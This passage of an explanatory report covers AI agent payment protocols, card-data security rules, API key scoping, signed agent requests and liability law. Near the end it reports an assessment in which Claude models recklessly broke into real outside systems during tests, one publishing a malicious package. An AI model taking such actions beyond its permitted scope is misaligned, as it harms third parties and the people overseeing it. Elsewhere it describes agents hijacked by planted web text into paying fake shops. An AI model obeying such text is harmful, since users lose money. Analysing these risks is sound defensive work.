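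AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available conditions, including permitted shops, an amount, a total budget and a range of dates. In its sample, the user allows up to $200 at one shop for one hour, and the agent signs a $199 payment 13 seconds later. The specification defines the amount limit as a whole number of cents, but one example gives 100.50, presumably in dollars. If one company wrote a $200 limit as 20,000 and another read the number as dollars, the agent could spend a hundred times the intended amount.

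An agent could also try to use one approval for several purchases. AP2 forbids this unless the earlier attempt was rejected, but it treats the agent as a potential attacker, so another party has to enforce the rule. The wallet can track how often an approval is used because it receives every payment request, but a shop can't because it doesn't see orders at other shops.

Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, in April 2026, and that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments working group. Version 0.2 came out at the same time, though The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that this is still a pre-release version. In July, the website-analysis company Lumar found long lists of partners but no verified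 case of another company using AP2 in production.

### The systems from OpenAI and Stripe, Visa and Mastercard

ACP's payment tokens have strict limits but carry no signature from the user, so the processor has to trust the AI company's claim that the user agreed. The AI company identifies itself with a bearer token, a kind of API key that works for whoever holds it, and signing the request is optional. Some processors are stricter. Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* requires a signature and a timestamp on each request.

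Stripe dates ACP's latest version to 17 April 2026. By then the protocol had lost its best-known use, Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. OpenAI closed it in March after about five months, and only about 30 merchants had ever gone live, according to Lumar's *ACP*. In November, Lumar described adoption as receding. Forkast is more optimistic and cites Microsoft's Copilot Checkout, which has used ACP since January. Adyen, a large payment processor, also supports ACP's tokens. These examples show that companies can use ACP, but not how many purchases go through it.

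Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) mainly helps a shop tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. The agent signs each request with its own key. The signature covers one website and one operation, such as browsing or paying. It soon expires, and a unique code prevents reuse. According to VentureBeat, the shop checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Because the agent, not the user, signs the request, the shop still depends on the agent to report the user's wishes accurately.

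Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 with twelve partners, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*. Visa's introduction for developers gives no version number. Visa (2026) said in November that more than 175 card issuers and 140 companies on the merchant side had joined Agentic Ready, its programme for testing agent payments. That programme is wider than the Trusted Agent Protocol, so these figures don't measure the protocol's adoption.

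Mastercard Agent Pay, which began in April 2025, gives each agent a token tied to it, with limits for each session and shop. According to Eco, a payments company that publishes guides to these systems, all US Mastercard cardholders had access by November 2025. That makes it the most widely available of the four, though cardholders with access may not use it.

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to provide proof of consent. Mastercard released it as open-source software in March 2026 and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance in April. It has up to three layers, and more specific layers expire sooner. According to Legal Context Protocol, the record that links a person to a card lasts about a year. The user's instructions last about 15 minutes if the user is present and between a day and 30 days otherwise. The agent's record of a particular action lasts about five minutes.

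| System | Evidence of consent | Main limits | Latest version | Adoption by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user signs, or signs conditions in advance | Shop, amount, budget and dates | 0.2, April 2026 | Early pilots |
| ACP | The AI company vouches for the user | One checkout, maximum amount and expiry | 17 April 2026 | ChatGPT checkout closed; Microsoft and some processors support it |
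| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent signs each request | One site and operation per signature | No number given; launched October 2025 | Launch partners; wider use unclear |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The user's signed instructions, where Verifiable Intent is in use | One agent, with session and shop limits | Agent Pay, April 2025; Verifiable Intent, March 2026 | Open to all US cardholders; actual use unclear |

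In a single purchase, an agent might identify itself through Visa's protocol, show a mandate and pay with a limited token. But the bank can check the user's instructions only if it receives them in a format it can process. In September 2026, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make their protocols compatible, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026).

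The same month, EMVCo published a draft framework that would let companies involved in a card payment register and look up what a consumer had authorised. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that the draft creates no new requirements for merchants. The draft was open for comment until 30 September and may lead to technical specifications.

### What a signed mandate can't prove

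A valid signature shows that someone with the user's key approved certain terms, but not that the user understood them or that the agent described the purchase honestly. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for obtaining informed consent, but the agent writes the mandate that the surface displays. For purchases made in the user's absence, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also requires the agent to restate what it thinks the user wants. This could catch a misunderstanding, but a deceived agent may restate the request correctly and then choose the wrong product, as happened in Debi and colleagues' tests.

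The same documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but checking whether seats are "close to the main stage" is harder unless somebody lists the acceptable ones. In Verifiable Intent, published as agent-intent, software can enforce numerical limits, but descriptions serve only as information. An agent that paid $995 for two seats at the back could therefore pass every automatic check.

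*SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, a 2026 survey separate from the one on attacks discussed earlier, finds gaps like this across all four stages of a payment: finding a seller, authorising the payment, carrying it out and keeping records. For example, an agent may find a counterfeit service with a convincing description, and the later stages will then correctly process a payment to the wrong party.

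Authorisation rules often apply to each payment separately, so an agent with a limit of $80 per payment can spend $790 by making ten payments of $79. AP2's budget condition prevents this if the company checking it keeps a running total. But the budget would not cover other agents with separate mandates, so several agents working together could still spend more than the user intended.

Payment records may show that money moved but not why the agent sent it or whether the seller delivered anything. The survey covers blockchain payments, but card payments have much the same gap. The main difference is that a cardholder can dispute a payment when the goods don't arrive.

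PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

### Stablecoin payments

Agents can also pay with stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. In x402, a standard for such payments, an agent requests a service, receives a price and a payment address, then repeats the request with a signed payment attached. x402 suits an agent that buys thousands of small pieces of data, because a card network would have to authorise each payment separately. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes an extension that connects AP2 to x402.

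The seller never receives a reusable card number, but the agent's wallet has a private key that may control its entire balance. If a thief steals the key and spends the funds, or the agent pays a fake seller, no issuing bank can reverse the payment once it is final. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but the thief may already have exchanged them for something else.

The simplest protection is to keep little money in the wallet, since an agent with an $80 balance can't lose $5,000. The owner can also use a programmable wallet that checks each payment against set limits, but like a mandate, these checks are weak when the agent has chosen the wrong seller. A402, a research design that the payments *SoK* describes, would complete a payment only when the seller releases the result. That could work for digital services, but not for physical goods such as shoes, which the system can't deliver.

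### What the card industry requires of shops and processors

None of these systems protects the ordinary card numbers that shops and processors already hold, which thieves took in the two campaigns of autumn 2026. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card networks enforce through contracts, sets rules for businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Version 4.0.1 came out in June 2024, and the last of its delayed requirements took effect on 31 March 2025, before the thefts.

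Several of its rules bear directly on the weaknesses that Gambit and SOCRadar reported:

| Reported weakness | Relevant PCI DSS rule |
|---|---|
| CVVs in a gateway's sales records | Shops and processors must not keep the CVV after authorisation, even in encrypted form |
| Attackers recovered an encryption key | Companies must restrict access to keys and protect the keys themselves |
| Skimmers on checkout pages | Companies must approve each script on a payment page and check for tampering |
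| Weak passwords | Passwords normally need at least 12 characters, and access to card-data systems needs a second form of identification |
| Passwords published in code | Companies must not write passwords for certain system accounts into source code |
| Databases open to outsiders | Systems that store card data must not be directly reachable from untrusted networks |

Companies must delete CVVs even if they are encrypted, because a thief who steals the data could also steal the encryption keys. The standard allows companies to store card numbers, which they may need for refunds or later payments, if the numbers are unreadable to anyone who copies the database.

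Encryption provides little protection if the key is stored next to the data. Under PCI DSS, a company can encrypt the key with a second key that it stores elsewhere, or keep the key in a secure hardware device. It must also limit how many people can access the key and how many places it is stored. Even then, an intruder who takes over the program that processes refunds may be able to use it to decrypt card numbers. A shop that stores only tokens avoids this problem because it has no card numbers to decrypt.

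The rules on checkout scripts are meant to stop skimmers, which copy the card before encryption or tokenisation can protect it. A shop must list the scripts on its payment page, explain why it needs each one and check for changes, by default at least once a week. If a shop takes 500 card payments a day and a skimmer appears just after a check, the thief could copy 3,500 cards before the next weekly check. More frequent checks are better, especially against an agent that can reinstall a skimmer every two minutes.

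Some small shops that leave all card handling to a processor no longer have to report on these two script rules in their yearly self-assessment. Since 2025 they have instead had to confirm that their sites aren't vulnerable to script attacks. This reduces paperwork, but a small shop may not have the expertise to judge whether its site is vulnerable.

SOCRadar's findings don't formally establish that any company broke PCI DSS. SOCRadar examined files on the attacker's server, but an assessor would need to examine the company's own systems and find out when and why it stored the data. Under PCI DSS, a company may hold an encrypted CVV while it waits for the bank to approve a payment. CVVs in more than a hundred thousand sales records would be hard to explain that way, but only an investigation of the gateway could determine whether there was a violation.

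### Short-lived and narrowly scoped API keys

The same principle applies to API keys. Many keys work from anywhere, for every service on an account, until somebody revokes them. A scoped key permits only certain actions, such as calling one AI model. It can also have its own spending cap or work only from the owner's servers. A short-lived key expires by itself, perhaps after an hour.

If the Brazilian tyre shop is right that its key gained access to Gemini without warning, restricting the key to the service it was made for would have prevented that access. The attackers who switched on AI services in other people's cloud accounts could not have done so with a restricted key, provided it also lacked permission to change settings.

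Giving keys a short lifetime limits both the bill and the number of further thefts. The thief who ran up $82,314 in Mexico spent about $1,700 an hour, so a key with an hour left would have limited the loss to about that much. In the earlier model of a loop from theft to AI access, agents found a new key every five hours, so each stolen key that lasted eight hours led to 1.6 more. If keys last one hour, each leads to only 0.2 more, and the loop soon ends.

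But a thief can still spend a lot in an hour. Jet Night's supplier spent nearly $1 million of a victim's money in under eight hours, or about $125,000 an hour on average. At that rate, a $100 cap on the key would have stopped the spending in about three seconds, if the provider could add up the charges quickly enough.

Short-lived keys are harder to manage. If each key lasts an hour, an agent that works for ten hours needs ten of them, and the service that issues them has to recognise the agent's harness each time. If the harness identifies itself with a permanent password, a thief can steal that instead. Many cloud providers avoid this by checking which machine or program is making the request, so the harness doesn't need to store a permanent secret. An intruder who controls that machine can still request new keys, so cancelling the current key won't help unless the owner also removes the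 intruder or blocks the machine.

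## Identifying agents and deciding who is responsible

Anyone who steals an API key can act in its owner's name, so the person billed may not be the person who used the key. To hold someone responsible, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, what it did, for whom, and with what permission. Evidence for one of these may not establish the others. For example, a signature can show which company's agent sent a request without showing that a customer asked for it.

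### Signed web requests

Most websites recognise a bot by its IP address or its user-agent string, a line of text the sender supplies to identify itself. Anyone can fake the string, and several companies may share an IP address. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a protocol that adds a signature to each request. The company behind an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes that web address. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then limit or block all requests signed under that address.

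A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed certain parts of the request, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone permitted the request. An operator can also switch to a new address or use several at once, so a provider that divides capacity among customers must work out which addresses belong together.

The minimum signature covers the website's name but not the page or the content of the request. Someone who copies a signed request can therefore send different requests to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Agents can prevent most of this by signing more of the request, but the protocol doesn't require it. The protocol also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The owner can remove the public key from the web address, but a website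 with a saved copy will accept the stolen key until it next refreshes that copy, which could take a day in the draft's example.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so a signature doesn't show that a language model is acting. This makes little difference when an API is overloaded, since a script can use just as much capacity, but it matters more to an investigator who wants to know whether a person or a model chose a harmful step.

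### How many agents sign their requests

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. Seven agents had stable user-agent strings and published internet addresses that a website could check. Six used browser-like strings and home or local connections, which made their traffic look human.

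Safety documentation was also thin. Of the 240 safety entries, eight per agent, 135 were blank. Only four agents had their own safety evaluations, separate from those of the underlying model, and 25 of the 30 had no published internal safety results. Twelve agents either offered no way to monitor usage or only notified users when they hit a rate limit, which makes overspending harder to notice. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information, and only four companies sent substantive comments, so some of the blanks may reflect unpublished tests.

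Signing has gained support since then. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Web Bot Auth on 1 September 2026 as a draft on the way to a standard. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, has a programme for signed agents, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also relies on signed requests. But as of late 2026 there is no public count of how many agents sign their requests. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Muse, the assistant Meta launched in September, browses Amazon's shop without identifying itself.

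### Proof of the user's permission

A delegation token is a digital record of what a user allows an agent to do. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents attach one to their web requests, so that a subscriber's agent can read what the subscriber has paid for. In Chowdhury's design, the token names one operator, one website, one type of access and an expiry time, so a stolen token can't be used with another operator's agent. Signed mandates serve a similar purpose for payments.

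Permission is harder to track when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tests a system in which each agent signs its requests to the next. The signature covers the sender, the receiver, the time, a one-time code and fingerprints of the content. An agent can still reuse a permission by putting it in a new, correctly signed request. To catch this, the receiver needs a separate record of used permissions. In the test system, each receiving agent kept that record in its own memory. If a company ran two copies of such an agent, the second would probably have no record that the first had accepted the permission.

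### Customer checks by AI and cloud companies

An AI company usually knows a customer by an email address and a payment card, though some ask for more. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI has asked organisations for government identification before they can use certain advanced models. Banks have a legal duty to identify their customers, but no general law in the US, the UK or the EU puts the same duty on AI companies. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but the proposal is not legally binding.

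Resellers complicate these checks. Both operators in the card thefts of autumn 2026 bought access through OpenRouter, so OpenRouter was probably better placed than the model companies to see all of one customer's activity. When access is stolen, an identity check may lead investigators to the wrong person. In the Jet Night case, even a perfect check at sign-up would have led them to the owner of the stolen keys. People can run a downloadable model without an account, though somebody still has to supply the hardware.

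### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is weak evidence if its owner can quietly change it. A hash chain makes changes detectable. For each new record r, the software computes a fingerprint h from the record and the previous fingerprint:

h₁ = H(r₁), and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ) for each later record

Here H is a hash function, like the one used to fingerprint orders in AP2's mandates. If someone edits record 500 in a log of 10,000, every fingerprint from the 500th onward stops matching. The owner could recompute all 9,501, so the chain is convincing only if an outsider regularly receives a copy of the latest fingerprint.

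In Chowdhury's system, the website signs a receipt for each request it serves, gives the agent a copy and adds the receipt to a chained log. Both sides then have evidence of what the website delivered and on what terms. The receipt can't show whether the agent told the truth about its purpose or what it did with the material.

An intact log can still contain an agent's false reports, a problem Gambit also faced. HaystackID, which works with electronic evidence, notes that records of an agent's conduct may also be split among the user's device, the user's account and an AI company's systems. A court may need all three to reconstruct one purchase.

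### The case against compulsory identification

If every agent had to identify itself, websites could learn more about their users. Large companies could decide which agents to admit, and criminals would ignore the rule.

The privacy problem has a partial solution. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual, because others could then use it to track that person. Chowdhury's tokens give each user a different pseudonym at each website. A website can tell that a visiting agent belongs to a subscriber but not which one, and two websites can't match their records by pseudonym. The company that issues the pseudonyms still knows who each user is, so users have to trust it.

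Concentration of control in a few companies is harder to avoid. More than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare, by Chowdhury's figures, and the company announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block AI agents by default from pages with advertising on newly added sites. Cloudflare also sells tools for managing bots, and one of its employees co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft with a Google employee. The protocol doesn't depend on either company, because any website can check signatures on its own server. Chowdhury's prototype did so, along with its other checks, in 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request. But a valid signature is of little use to a small developer if the operators of large sites admit only agents from developers they already know.

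Meunier and Major say the protocol is for honest clients, not criminals. Websites can still benefit indirectly by reserving capacity for signed traffic and putting tighter limits on the rest. They have to be careful, because ordinary people's browsers don't sign requests either. The draft warns that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated or evasive.

### The argument for user-authorised agents

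Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents should identify themselves and that websites should accept obligations in return. A website should normally let anyone entitled to use its service send an agent, and it should disclose which agents it blocks and why. Where users could visit anonymously, their agents could prove that somebody had authorised them without revealing who.

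Under Pattison and colleagues' test, websites could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means that works. Server load and fraud count as good reasons, but protecting a company's competitive position does not. Platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. A website could respond by limiting the rate of requests, but a complete ban would be hard to justify if the rate limit solved the problem.

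One step in their argument is weak. They say a website may stop a subscriber from sharing access with a friend because the friend would otherwise have to pay, whereas an agent gains nothing for itself. That is true of the agent, but the company behind it earns fees and may collect data. Their proposal also has no legal force. They suggest new legislation and action by the FTC against websites that block agents secretly, and mention a bill that Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026.

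### Amazon and Perplexity

The main court case on agents' access to websites concerns Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome in the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction against Perplexity's AI agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which the court took to mean a person. Perplexity's Comet assistant sends screenshots to the company's servers and gets instructions back, but the user's own browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the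 user accesses Amazon and the assistant is a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, says that it and two civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject that reading.

The ruling is narrow. The result might differ if the AI company's servers contacted the website directly, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, according to an excerpt in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

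Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of having misled the court. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse, saying it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them.

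On 1 December the trial judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. Because the August ruling was based on which computer contacted Amazon, the remaining claims may depend on whether the mobile version works the same way.

### The law in the US, the UK and the EU

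| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse | CFAA: intentional access without authorisation or beyond it | Computer Misuse Act 1990: making a computer do something in order to gain access the person knows is unauthorised | Directive 2013/40: intentional access without right by breaching a security measure |
| Customer's share of an unauthorised card payment | Credit: at most $50. Debit: $50 or $500 depending on how soon the customer reports a lost card, and possibly more after 60 days | Usually at most £35 | Usually at most €50 |
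| Reporting stolen personal data | State laws with differing deadlines | To the regulator within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Same as the UK |
| Reporting AI incidents | No general federal duty; California covers certain critical incidents | No general duty | AI Act, for high-risk systems and the most capable models |

The refund rules come from Regulations Z and E in the US, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 in the UK and the second Payment Services Directive in the EU. In the UK and the EU, the bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can lose the right to a refund. None of these rules entitles the owner of a stolen API key to a refund from the AI company.

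Deliberately overwhelming an API can also be a crime. The CFAA counts reduced availability as damage, and the EU directive covers seriously hindering a computer system. Both require intent. British law also covers recklessness, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. An operator whose agent gets stuck in a retry loop would rarely meet any of these tests.

Data-breach laws differ in what they cover. European law protects any information about an identifiable person. California's notification law covers a card number only together with any security code needed to use it, so the law may not apply when only card numbers are stolen.

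Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which usually don't include shopping agents, and sets a normal deadline of 15 days, or two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A large theft of card data might qualify on the last ground, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but an API outage of a few hours probably wouldn't qualify.

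### Did the user authorise a deceived agent's payment?

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the agent typed a card number into a malicious form. If a thief later charges that card, the thief has made the payment, and the cardholder can normally claim a refund. In Guardio's test, the agent paid a fake Walmart store. No court appears to have settled whether the user authorised such a payment.

The bank can argue that the customer authorised the payment. British and EU law treat a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank, and the customer chose to give the agent a card. In the US, Regulation E's definition of unauthorised transfers excludes payments made by a person to whom the customer gave the means of access. An agent isn't a person in the ordinary sense, but this may not help the customer, because if the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under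 a different law, the payment looks like the customer's own mistake. Treating agents as tools, which protects people's freedom to use them, could therefore weaken their claims to refunds.

The user can reply that they agreed to buy from Walmart, not to pay an impostor. Under the UK and EU rules, a record that somebody used the card doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A fake shop knows this, but the user's dispute is with a bank that may not have known, and a model law isn't binding until a country adopts it.

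The user's claim is strongest when the agent breaks a recorded limit. If a mandate allows $80 and the agent pays $500, the bank can see that the payment exceeded the permission. If the agent pays $79 to the wrong shop, the user probably has a better chance disputing the payment on the ordinary ground that the goods never arrived. British credit-card customers may also have a claim against the card company under the Consumer Credit Act if the goods cost more than £100. British banks must usually reimburse up to £85,000 to customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, but that scheme doesn't cover card payments.

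### Responsibility in three cases

Several companies may contribute to one agent's behaviour, and each knows only part of the risk. The model supplier knows the model's weaknesses but not how a customer will use it, and the customer may not know about those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest dividing responsibility by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while keeping the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI. The table combines this approach with existing law to indicate who is likely to be responsible for what. It is only a guide because courts have decided few of these questions.

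| Party | Criminal operator | Hijacked agent | Harm nobody intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Criminally liable | A victim, but possibly liable to others for weak safeguards | Liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions |
| User or cardholder | A victim, normally entitled to a refund | May have to show that the payment was unauthorised | Often pays the bill first |
| Model supplier | Should act on signs of abuse; has few specific duties to screen customers | May share responsibility for a weakness it knew about and didn't disclose | Same, and more if it also ran the agent |
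| Model-access reseller | Often best placed to identify the customer | Can pause unusual use | Minor role, unless it sets the spending limits |
| Harness author | Liable mainly for knowingly helping criminals | May share responsibility for an unrepaired flaw | Same, for instance for retries without a limit |
| Shop | Must protect card data and report a breach | Often loses the money in a dispute | Usually another victim |
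| Bank | Refunds the cardholder and may reclaim the money | Makes the first decision on the refund | Involved only if a payment went wrong |

The autumn card thefts are the simplest case legally. The operators told the agents to attack, and leaving the technical steps to software is no defence. Finding the operators is harder, because neither Gambit nor SOCRadar has named any. Strix and Cairn are published tools that honest security testers also use. In Britain, supplying such a tool is an offence if the supplier intends it for crime or believes somebody is likely to use it that way. Either would be hard to prove against the developer of a general testing tool.

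When an outsider hijacks an agent, the outsider commits the offence. The British wording fits this case well, because someone who plants text on a web page can cause another person's computer to act. Responsibility for the loss is less clear. A company that gives its agent unlimited access to a customer's card has ignored a known risk, so its defence is much weaker than that of a company that used a limited token, asked for confirmation and still lost $80.

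The best-documented case of harm nobody intended comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they carried on recklessly despite signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

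A prosecutor would struggle with these facts because the model isn't a person and the testers meant to attack a simulation. A civil claim for negligence is more plausible, since it would depend on whether the testers could have foreseen the mistake and taken reasonable precautions. An obvious precaution is to check that a hacking test has no route to the internet. Responsibility falls mainly on whoever ran the test and controlled the connection. The model's supplier shares responsibility if its reckless behaviour made the accident worse, and an AI company that tests its own model has both roles. Each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so a company that repeated the mistake in 2027 would have a weaker defence.

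Anthropic's finding that the models hid nothing is reassuring, but the company was assessing its own product. Outsiders could rely on the finding more if they had access to tamper-evident logs of the tests.

### Proposals for systemic harm

Liability usually compensates one victim at a time and does little to prevent a failure that spreads across many companies. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published by a forum of four UK regulators (the DRCF), warns that harm can arise across a network even if each agent looks harmless. It suggests tools to monitor whole networks, maps of how systems connect, and clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for human approval. The regulators say the paper isn't policy. They also say that existing duties apply to agents, and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation using it.

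Reed and colleagues go further, arguing that supervising companies after the fact won't work when an agent's behaviour is hard to predict, and that regulation should also cover the companies that develop and adapt AI systems. Microsoft funded their research, although such a rule would probably apply to Microsoft.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests. Such a test could simulate the failure of one model supplier, then measure how much traffic reaches the others and how many agents retry at once. This could reveal correlated behaviour before it causes an accident. But a stress test covers only the scenarios its designers thought of, and its results may go out of date when a supplier changes its model.

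| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computer-misuse, refund and data-breach laws | Binding |
| EU AI Act reports by suppliers of the most capable models | Binding |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act: incident reports and resilience tests | Binding on financial firms, including many payment companies |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary |
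| Web Bot Auth | Draft standard, voluntary |
| Stress tests specific to AI | Recommended by a parliamentary committee |
| Network monitoring and approval thresholds | Suggested in the UK regulators' paper |
| A right to send an agent to a website | Proposed by researchers |

Mandatory reports mostly go to regulators, so another company facing the same agents may never see them. Through a shared reporting system, companies could learn which model, harness and signing address were involved, and how much capacity the agents used. Companies may hesitate to contribute, because a report can help an attacker or a claimant's lawyer. But secrecy also makes incidents harder to investigate. During the May outage, Wikimedia's engineers didn't know that OpenAI's agents were among the service's users. Signed requests and a prompt report from OpenAI would have let them check during the outage whether those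 agents were contributing to it.
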